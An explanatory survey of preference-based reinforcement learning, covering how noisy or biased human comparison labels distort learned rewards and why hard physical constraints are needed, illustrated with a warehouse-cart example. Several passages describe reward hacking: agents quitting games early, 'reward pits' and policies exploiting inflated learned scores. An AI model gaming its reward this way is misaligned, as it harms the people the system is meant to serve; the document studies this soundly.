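# Combining noisy human preference labels with hard physical constraints in reinforcement learning

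## Preference labels, learned rewards and constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a machine or program by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a statistical model learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. The related field of safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the learner must respect whatever the reward, such as a maximum torque or a stopping distance. A robot that works among people usually needs both, because its designers cannot specify everything people want from it but can specify, often quite exactly, a few things it must never do. People's choices contain mistakes that carry over into the learned reward, and a learner that pursues this reward hard enough will also learn behaviour that the reward favours only by mistake.

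### States, actions, policies and trajectories

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. At each step the agent observes a state s; for a vehicle that might be its position, its speed and its sensor readings. It takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and a reward function R(s, a) scores the step. A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it may choose at random with fixed odds. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of one is a segment. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

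R(τ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

All of this requires a reward function, and for many useful tasks nobody has a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which formula would work. A simple formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases of this, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

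### Compare, fit, optimise

Learning from comparisons instead goes back to 2011, and Christiano and colleagues applied it to large neural networks. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later. Many writers use it to mean learning from comparisons, though it now also covers corrections, ratings and comments in plain language. Christiano and colleagues' method has three steps.

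A human annotator watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Pairs that the annotator declines to compare are left out of the data. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. A neural network then learns to score single steps so that the clips people preferred have higher total scores. This score is the learned reward, an estimate of the true value, which is how good the behaviour really is for the people concerned. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy using the learned reward in place of the real one.

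The steps run at the same time, so people keep judging clips of the agent's latest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward for the video game Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The agent trained on that reward learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

The method needs few labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 labels came close to matching training on the real reward, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Their labels were mostly a little less useful than synthetic labels computed from the real reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, and on one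 task they did better.

This approach is still in use nearly a decade later. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot arms, describes the field as learning rewards from pairwise comparisons, often with the same statistical model that Christiano and colleagues used, and notes that human labels are slow and costly to collect. One alternative is to have a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text as input, judge the pairs, but it also makes mistakes. Many systems and benchmarks instead use a scripted teacher, a program that labels every pair according to the real reward. *SPEAR* rightly calls this unrealistic, since results obtained only with perfect labels don't show how a method handles incorrect ones.

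### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If the learned reward gives segments A and B the totals R̂(A) and R̂(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(A) − R̂(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap between two players' chess ratings predicts the odds of a win in a similar way.

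Training picks the scores that make the recorded labels least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(A ≻ B) + μ₂ log P(B ≻ A) ]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the annotator chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the model currently scores A higher than B by 1. A label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31, so training on a run of labels for B will shrink the gap and then reverse it. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the gap settles at about 1. Disagreement among annotators is therefore the only information about how far apart two options lie.

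However, pairwise data can identify only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A learned reward can therefore rank behaviours, but its zero is arbitrary, and no point on its scale separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour.

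The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues rejected this and assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which turns P into 0.05 + 0.9P and caps it at 95%. This accounts for slips that differ from one judgement to the next, but not for errors that consistently favour the same side.

Annotators can judge only what they can see. The simulated robotics tasks originally included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because torque is not directly visible to a person watching a clip, so the penalty could not represent that person's preferences. Removing it is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot, torque that annotators can't see in the clip can still strip a gear.

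### Budgets and hard limits

Limits of this kind need their own place in the mathematics, and the constrained Markov decision process provides it. Beside the reward r there is a cost c(s, a), a number that counts constraint violations, and a budget d, the most cost that is allowed. In the notation of Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the task is to

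maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that can happen under the policy. A policy that keeps within the budget is feasible, and the agent looks for the best of the feasible ones. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the popularity of this version to a convenience: cost has the same form as reward, a discounted sum, so an algorithm can combine the two with a weight and reuse its existing machinery.

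The catch is in the E. A limit on average cost says nothing definite about any single run, and Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, stress that even the optimal policy can meet the budget while individual trajectories break the limit. A hard constraint has to hold at every step of every run:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ with probability 1, for every t

With a cost that counts violations, the threshold ξ is zero, so no step of any run may incur a cost. This is stricter than a budget on average cost. A policy that meets it has an average cost of zero and satisfies every budget, but a policy that commits one violation in every hundred runs has an average cost of at most 0.01 and still satisfies a budget of 0.05. The two requirements are equivalent only when the budget is exactly zero, because costs are never negative and a run without violations cannot offset a run with one.

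Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations, including an intermediate one that caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts constraints into three levels, according to whether a system guarantees them, satisfies them with a stated probability, or only encourages them. It places limits on expected cost at the lowest level, next to simple penalties. That placement seems right for a machine that can injure someone, even though limits on expected cost are the field's most popular formulation. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes step-by-step constraints as essential for autonomous driving and for robots that handle objects.

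### What a machine cannot do, must not do, and had better not do

The phrase "physical constraint" covers two different things, and people's dislikes make a third that is easy to confuse with them.

Some physical constraints are limits that a machine cannot exceed. A cart with a top speed of 3 m/s will not reach 5 m/s, whatever the policy commands. Nobody needs to enforce such a limit on the real machine, but a simulator should include it, or the agent will learn to rely on abilities it does not have.

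Other actions are possible but harmful, such as the cart taking a blind corner at full speed. Many limits that engineers call physical are of this kind. For example, a motor can often run above its rated power for a while before it overheats. Hard constraints are meant to forbid such actions, because physics determines their consequences but does not prevent them.

Some behaviour is merely unpleasant to people, such as jerky starts, dawdling or a route that passes too close to somebody's desk. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, argue that a single score for robot behaviour fails to separate what is required from what is only desired. Their cleaning robot must pick up every small object from the floor, but the order is a matter of taste. They observe that designers often know the requirements in advance and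 that these stay fixed, whereas tastes differ between users and change over time. Their requirements are task goals, but the argument applies reasonably well to stopping distances too. It makes sense to ask people about their tastes, because they know them best.

Danger and dislike are not always easy to tell apart, though. In driving, as Li, Ruan and Geng note, uncomfortable manoeuvres and some risky ones are hard to quantify and partly subjective, and no engineer can write down a rule for them. One can then try to infer the limit from human judgements too. This gives a learned constraint, whereas a known constraint is written down in advance from physics or engineering. Unreliable labels cannot affect a known constraint, because it never depended on them, but a learned constraint can inherit the errors it is supposed to guard against.

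### A cart in a warehouse

In an invented example, a warehouse cart can drive at 1, 2 or 3 m/s. It brakes at 2 m/s², and its sensors have a range of 1.5 m ahead. A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so v²/(2b) must not exceed 1.5 m for the cart.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Within 1.5 m? | Annotators' score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | yes | 0 | 0 |
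| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | no | 2 | −5 |

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, which is why going from 2 to 3 m/s is so much more dangerous. If a person steps out 1.5 m ahead of a cart moving at 3 m/s, the cart is still moving at about 1.7 m/s when it reaches them, even with the brakes fully on. The constraint therefore has to limit the cart's speed even when nothing is in its way.

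Real machines follow rules of this kind. *SafeGuardPF* (2016) reports trials of a mobile robot that always had to keep enough distance to stop completely, even if a nearby person turned and walked straight at it. ISO (2023), the international standards body, includes automated guided carts in its safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that safe control of such vehicles depends on the braking system and especially on detecting people.

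The rule is reliable only if its numbers are accurate. The calculation ignores reaction time, and a delay of a quarter of a second would use up the whole margin at 2 m/s. If a slippery floor halved the deceleration to 1 m/s², the cart would need 2 m to stop from that speed, so 2 m/s would also be unsafe. In the example, the numbers are correct and there is no delay.

The annotators watch short clips of the cart in a clear aisle, where faster looks better. The learned reward reproduces their scores of 0, 1 and 2 perfectly, so an agent that maximises it drives at 3 m/s. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotators choose 3 m/s over 2 m/s 73% of the time. Someone who judged by the true values, in which 3 m/s scores −5 because of collisions that the clips do not show, would make that choice about once in 400 comparisons.

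Suppose the cart's constraint counts 1 for each run at 3 m/s and limits the average to 0.1 per run. The policy that maximizes the reward learned from the annotators' scores then drives at 3 m/s on one run in ten and at 2 m/s on the rest. Compared with always driving at 2 m/s, this policy raises the learned reward from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.4, even though it satisfies the constraint. A hard constraint would forbid every run at 3 m/s.

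Two questions remain. The first is when label errors leave the policy unchanged and when they lead it to send the cart out at 3 m/s. The second is what a constraint can do about these errors, since even a correct constraint that rules out 3 m/s leaves the choice between 1 and 2 m/s to the same annotators.

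## How human preference labels go wrong

The effect of wrong preference labels depends on which comparisons people get wrong and whether their mistakes favour one side, as well as on how many labels are wrong. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over all the comparisons, nine out of ten labels about late braking are right, but if they all fall on the tenth of comparisons that involve late braking, none of those labels are right. Label noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next, such as a slip of the finger, and annotator bias is error that leans the same way each time.

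### Hesitation, slips and near-ties

The Bradley–Terry model already contains some noise, since it gives the worse clip a chance of winning. Researchers who simulate annotators usually add a constant β, which sets how reliably the annotator picks the better clip:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the true value of a clip. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and when β is large the annotator almost always chooses the better clip. At β = 1 the error rate is about 48% when the clips differ by 0.1 in true value and 0.25% when they differ by 6. Doubling β has the same effect on the labels as doubling every true value, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether an annotator is careful or the difference is large.

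Slips are another matter, because people press the wrong key on easy comparisons as often as on hard ones. The usual model reverses each label with a fixed probability ε:

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This corresponds to ε = 5%, because half of random answers are right by chance. Increasing ε from 0 to 10% raises the error rate for clips that differ by 6 from 0.25% to about 10%.

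Annotators make errors on near-ties when they have to choose between clips that look the same to them. Letting them answer "equal" removes most of these errors. For *AlignDiff* (2023), a method for adjusting a robot's style of movement, annotators compared clips of a simulated two-legged walker on attributes such as speed. Their answers matched the true speed 86% of the time and the true torso height 84% of the time. Excluding the pairs they called equal raised these figures to 97% and 98%. Most of the mismatches were therefore pairs that annotators called equal but the simulator recorded as different, which is a fairly harmless kind of error.

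People may also judge a clip mainly by how it ends. A simulation can reproduce this by weighting the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t), so that early steps count for less, the reverse of ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight. A robot that lurches at the start and finishes smoothly will then look better than it should.

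### The simulated annotators of B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built these faults into a benchmark that later researchers have used widely. Its program first discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward to be worth judging. It then records a tie if the two totals are close enough. Otherwise it picks a clip by the Bradley–Terry formula, and finally it reverses the answer with probability ε. The benchmark has six annotators, each of which departs from a perfect one in at most one respect:

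| Annotator | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry odds |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one label in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

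Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms coped with labels from the Skip and Equal annotators, which were even more useful than perfect labels on the harder walking task. But they often did badly with labels from Stoc and Mistake, the annotators most prone to wrong answers.

All six of B-Pref's simulated annotators start from the true reward, which limits what the benchmark can test. In the warehouse example, Stoc would prefer 3 m/s to 2 m/s in about 0.25% of comparisons and Mistake in about 10%, compared with 73% for the human annotators. Only Myopic can consistently favour the wrong answer, and only when a clip begins badly and ends well. An algorithm can therefore do well on B-Pref without being able to handle annotators who all overlook the same danger.

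### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of comparison than on others. To study this, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaced the fixed ε with a function N(A, B), the probability that the annotator reverses the correct label for the pair A and B. Uniform flips are the special case in which N is constant. The study corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and, at each level, varied only which labels were wrong.

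They used three simulated locomotion tasks (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (Hammer, Button Press and Sweep Into). They mainly tested *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm designed to withstand wrong labels. RIME ignores labels that are very unlikely under the current learned reward, and reverses the least likely ones.

| Noise type | Which labels are wrong | RIME's average return, compared with uniform flips |
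|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Pairs of clips with similar states and actions | Higher on Walker from 20% up, lower on Hammer and Button Press at every rate |
| Magnitude | Pairs with a large difference in one feature, such as joint torque | Higher on Walker at every rate, and on Button Press and Sweep Into from 20% up |
| Uncertainty | Pairs with almost equal learned rewards | Lower on HalfCheetah and Button Press at every rate |
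| Similarity and uncertainty | Similar clips with almost equal learned rewards | Lower on HalfCheetah and Quadruped at every rate |
| Magnitude and uncertainty | Pairs with a large difference in torque and almost equal learned rewards | Lower on all three locomotion tasks at every rate |
| Adversarial | Pairs whose wrong label RIME is least likely to catch | Higher on Walker at every rate, lower on all three arm tasks at every rate |

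The similarity results in the table use plain distance between the recorded numbers. Li and colleagues also measured similarity with a neural network that compresses each clip. On HalfCheetah, this version was harder than uniform flips at every rate.

RIME often handles magnitude noise easily, probably because the wrong labels share an obvious feature. Uncertainty noise is hard because RIME detects a wrong label by its conflict with a confident prediction. When the learned reward scores two clips equally, either label adds 0.69 to the loss, so RIME cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one. On HalfCheetah with 40% wrong labels, RIME's average return was 309 under uniform flips, 2 under uncertainty noise, and nearly zero when the errors fell on pairs that were both similar and uncertain.

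Over the three locomotion tasks, feature-dependent noise gave a lower return than uniform flips in 20 of 24 comparisons at the 10% rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. These counts are uncertain because each average comes from five runs with a wide spread, and all eight comparisons for a given task and rate share the same uniform baseline, so chance variation in that baseline shifts all eight. Li and colleagues also tuned the mix of magnitude and uncertainty separately for each task and rate, so that noise is close to a worst case. The results are good evidence that errors at the same rate can do very different amounts of damage, but weak evidence for any exact ranking of the noise types.

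Among the algorithms without a filter for wrong labels, PEBBLE, on which RIME is based, did worse under the mix of magnitude and uncertainty than under uniform flips in 91% of cases. SURF often did worst of all on HalfCheetah, plausibly because it labels extra pairs with its own learned reward and so multiplies its mistakes. RUNE, which seeks out behaviour whose reward is uncertain, was the steadiest. RIME's filter works on uniform flips but not on every kind of error, and RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

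### Disagreement and shared bias

Most projects pool labels from several people. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated such a pool with 100 annotators. Each had a β of 1, 5 or infinity, a γ between 0.8 and 1, a flip rate between 0 and 20%, and its own threshold for calling a tie. The program derives all their labels from one true reward, so the simulation includes differences in how well people judge but not in what they want.

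Real annotators also differ in what they want. When three people labelled the same 100 pairs for *AlignDiff*, they agreed on speed 84% of the time and on how human the walk looked 72% of the time. Excluding answers of "equal" raised agreement to 99% on speed but only 86% on humanness. Disagreement about speed was therefore mostly about whether a difference was large enough to mention, while disagreement about humanness was partly a difference of opinion. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) similarly reports that most, but not all, scores from five people judging robot hands pointed the same way.

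Pooling labels can hide such differences. If half the annotators strongly prefer a fast cart and half strongly prefer a slow one, the labels split evenly and the learned reward scores both speeds the same, as it would if no annotator had a preference. This may be why none of the methods tested in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) fitted a set of crowd-sourced labels well. The paper suggests that the crowd held several distinct preferences, which those methods were not built to capture.

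Shared bias is harder to notice because the annotators agree. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) could detect it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* because video games have a score. They compared human labels with synthetic labels computed from that score, and treated random mislabelling and consistent mismatch with the score as separate causes of failure. Human labels worked clearly worse than synthetic ones in three of nine games and better in one.

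The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in promising directions. They meant this to help, but it created "reward pits", where the agent collected learned reward by repeating useless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge they also marked the agent down for dying, arguably rightly, although dying does not lower the game's score. Whether a consistent difference between the labels and the score counts as bias depends on what the designers take the true value to be, and a robot at work has no official score to compare the labels with.

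### Measured error rates

Few researchers have measured how often real people mislabel behaviour in control tasks, and the results vary widely. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their contractors mislabelled 5–10% of the time, in experiments that used 3,400 or 6,800 labels per run. The *AlignDiff* annotators erred on only 2–3% of the pairs they did not call equal, but they were answering narrow factual questions, such as which walker was faster.

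The highest disagreement rate for human labels here comes from Cheng and colleagues, who asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to help train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students were told only the goal. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. With so few labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Some of the disagreement may also reflect a different idea of a good backflip. The researchers' algorithm, RIME, still learned to do consecutive backflips from these labels, which suggests that many of the errors were on comparisons that mattered little.

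The vision-language models tested as annotators on these tasks make many mistakes. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) report error rates of up to 40% in *TREND*, which presents a method for training on noisy labels. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, they measured error rates of 36.4% on a drawer-opening task and up to 50%, no better than chance, on hammering and button-pressing.

Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the task. The error rate for balancing a pole fell from 45.8% with the smallest model to 0.8% with the largest. For pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, it fell only from 46.3% to 29.6%.

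The pole-balancing task also shows that an error rate alone can be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. An agent trained on the smallest model's labels scored −201, far better than the −2,237 scored with labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate, because most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images. But agents trained on the larger models' labels did worse than those trained with uniform flips at the same error rates, and each of those results comes from a single run.

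*RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a project on learning from robot failures, found 82.2% agreement between a Gemini model's annotations and a human reference, compared with 92.5% between human annotators. Agreement here measures the overlap between lists of failure types, so neither figure can be converted into an error rate for preference labels.

### What a video leaves out

Some bias comes from what annotators cannot see. A video does not show torque, how hard a gripper squeezes, or whether a hidden part of the arm is scraping against a shelf. Annotators can judge these only by their visible effects, which may appear long after the clip ends.

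A braking margin is even harder to see, because it matters only when something blocks the warehouse cart's path, and most clips don't show that. At 3 m/s the cart cannot stop within the range of its sensors, but in an empty aisle it looks quick and competent. If somebody steps out in front of it in one clip out of 1,000, even a perfectly attentive annotator who watches 600 clips has a 55% chance of never seeing the danger.

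The closest experimental evidence concerns visible details that are easy to miss. In the football task, the goal sometimes almost hides the ball, and in one comparison the vision-language model judged the ball to be out of view when it was already in the goal. Li and colleagues expect people to make similar mistakes, and to misjudge clips in which large torques make the movement look unstable. They simulated these errors and left it to later user studies to measure how often people make them.

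Better displays could help. *FARPLS* (2024) is a web-based labelling system that presents features of robots' trajectories to help people compare them. A similar display could show torque or stopping distance beside the video, but a stopping distance of 2.25 m means little to an annotator who does not know how far the sensors reach.

### What annotators believe the machine can do

A clip ends before all the consequences of an action are known, so annotators have to imagine the rest. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the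 edge.

One model of human preferences keeps the logistic form of Bradley–Terry but replaces the reward of each step with its advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average from the same state. In this model, the annotator computes the advantage for an imagined agent, which may differ from the real one. Suppose that a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one leads to either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. An annotator who believes that the agent will succeed 80% of the time values the risky action at 6 and prefers it. If the agent in fact succeeds 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4.

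Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes a simple agent that follows noiseless labels exactly. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100δ, so even a small misjudgement could in principle cause a much larger loss of return.

They then simulated a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and the simulated annotator assumed a rate that could be wrong. When the agent never acted at random, the average return was 7.9 if the annotator assumed the correct rate and 1.7 if it assumed 30%. When half the agent's actions were random, the average return was −7.4 if the annotator assumed the correct rate and −10.9 if it assumed only 10%. The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four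 agents tested. For the agent with 10% random actions, assuming none was slightly better.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels by asking 259 people to judge a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

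After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that beliefs about a machine can change preferences, but it does not measure how large the error is in ordinary labelling.

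Its practical advice still seems sensible. Designers can tell annotators about limits that are not obvious, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and periodically show them the agent's latest behaviour. For the warehouse cart, designers would tell annotators its stopping distance at each speed and the range of its sensors.

### Why noise and bias need different remedies

Independent errors cancel out when enough people judge the same pair. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is still wrong 32% of the time, and reducing that to about 2% takes 101 annotators per pair, which is expensive.

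When annotators share a bias, collecting more labels makes the result worse. If bias leads each annotator to prefer the cart at 3 m/s 73% of the time, a majority of five prefers it 87% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always does. A learned reward isn't set by majority vote, but it has the same problem because more labels only make it reproduce the 73% more exactly.

Collecting more labels can correct some feature-dependent errors but not others. Asking more people helps if they get a certain kind of pair wrong 30% of the time, but not if they get it wrong 70% of the time, even when such pairs are so rare that the overall error rate looks low. Repeated labelling cannot reveal the problem either, because most annotators agree on the wrong answer.

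Designers can reduce the effect of noise by collecting more labels, allowing ties, and assuming a realistic rate of flipped labels. To reduce bias, they have to change what annotators see and know, or check the labels against independent evidence, such as force-sensor readings or crash-test results.

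## How label errors change the learned reward and the policy

Label errors affect the agent's behaviour in two stages. Training first fits a reward to the labels, and the agent then searches for the behaviour that this learned reward scores highest. Random flips in the labels mainly shrink the differences between scores, and enough extra labels can make up for that. Bias can put the scores in the wrong order, which extra labels do not correct. Either kind of error can do more damage at the second stage, because an agent that maximises the learned reward also finds behaviours that it scores too highly.

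### What random flips do to the scores

If every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, the model of slips from the previous section gives the chance of a label for A as

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

where P is the chance without flips. If A's true score is 1 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model gives P = 0.731. With 20% flips, P′ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.731 = 0.639. Standard training makes no allowance for flips, so it fits the gap that would produce 63.9% without them. That gap is ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57.

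| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.40 |

When a fraction e of the labels is flipped, small reward gaps between clips shrink to 1 − 2e times their true size, and large gaps shrink much more. With 20% of labels flipped, even a terrible clip wins a fifth of its comparisons, so the fitted gap for a pair cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

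If the label error rate e is below 50%, the better clip still gets more than half of the labels, so the learned reward ranks the clips correctly given enough data. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% the ranking reverses.

A learned reward that ranks outcomes in the right order can still lead to the wrong policy, because flips shrink a large danger proportionally more than a small benefit. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the best policy would stay the same, unless the agent also had to weigh the reward against a fixed penalty. Suppose the warehouse cart's annotators could see the danger and judged by the true values, which are 0 at 1 m/s, 1 at 2 m/s and −5 at 3 m/s. With 20% of labels flipped, and unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0, 0.43 and −1.17. Now suppose the speed controller is faulty, so a command for 2 m/s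 sometimes produces 3 m/s. Under the true values, 2 m/s is a better command than 1 m/s only if this happens less than 17% of the time, but under the learned scores it is better up to 27%.

### How many more labels flips require

If a fraction e of labels is flipped, the better clip's expected share of the labels changes from P to P′, where P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). Its lead over an even split is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. Random variation in an average of n labels falls as 1/√n, so detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. These multiples apply to close comparisons and are somewhat higher when one clip is clearly better.

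Im and Li (2025) derive the same factor for language models in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They find that the data requirement grows at least this fast when a model represents the two sides of a preference in similar ways. If the representations are far apart and there are enough samples, the error stays close to zero until the flip rate gets near 50%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements with up to half of the labels flipped. Accuracy began to drop at a higher flip rate on the set with the better-separated representations.

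Results from control tasks fit the formula surprisingly well. It predicts that an algorithm needs 2.25 times as many labels at 30% flips as at 20%, so doubling the labels should almost make up the difference. When Cheng and colleagues gave RIME 500 labels on the Walker task, its average return was 806 at 20% flips and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised it to 741. On a button-pressing task, success fell from 92% at 20% flips to 39% at 30%, and doubling the labels at 30% raised it to 80%. However, the formula does not describe RIME's filter, and each figure averages only a few runs.

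### Why the policy can do much worse than the reward

A common measure of a learned reward is its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better clip the higher score. But test comparisons usually resemble the training data, and an agent that maximises the reward may reach situations unlike those in that data.

Suppose an agent can choose among 200 behaviours. A hundred are common in the labelled clips, each with a true value of 1, and the errors in their learned scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other hundred rarely appear in the clips, each with a true value of 0, and their score errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the learned reward ranks a common behaviour above a rare one 84% of the time. But the highest score is about 1.25 among the common behaviours and about 2.5 among the rare ones, so an agent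 that picks the highest score almost always picks a rare behaviour, whose true value is 0.

Over-optimisation of a learned reward gets worse with a longer search, because more candidates give more chances of a large error in the reward. Fresh labels on the agent's latest behaviour can correct an inflated score, but only if the annotators recognise that the behaviour is bad.

In one experiment on a language model, label errors lowered accuracy slightly but made the model's responses much worse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained a small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons and uses the change in a response's probability as its learned reward. Flipping 10% of the labels in HH_Golden, a set of chat responses, lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%. The trained model's win rate against its version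 from before preference training, as judged by another language model, fell from 87% to 34%, which means the preference training had made the model worse.

The mismatch was reversed on a second dataset, UltraFeedback. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was close to chance at 52%, but the win rate was 64%, only 3 points lower than without flips. The flips in both experiments depended on the content of the responses, and DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise. The results are therefore indirect evidence for over-optimisation, but they show that accuracy can be a poor predictor of the policy's win rate.

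Random errors can harm a policy even when it cannot exploit them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) studies an algorithm that generates several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A correct answer should earn 1 and an incorrect one 0, but each kind of reward is flipped with a fixed probability. The paper proves that these errors weaken the learning signal. The penalty for moving away from the original model stays the same, so the policy settles at a lower success rate. In a test on school mathematics, a small model reached 74% accuracy with correct rewards, but 66% when 20% of incorrect answers earned a reward and 30% of correct answers did not. A learned reward is more dangerous because its mistakes are consistent, so the agent can learn to repeat whatever triggers them.

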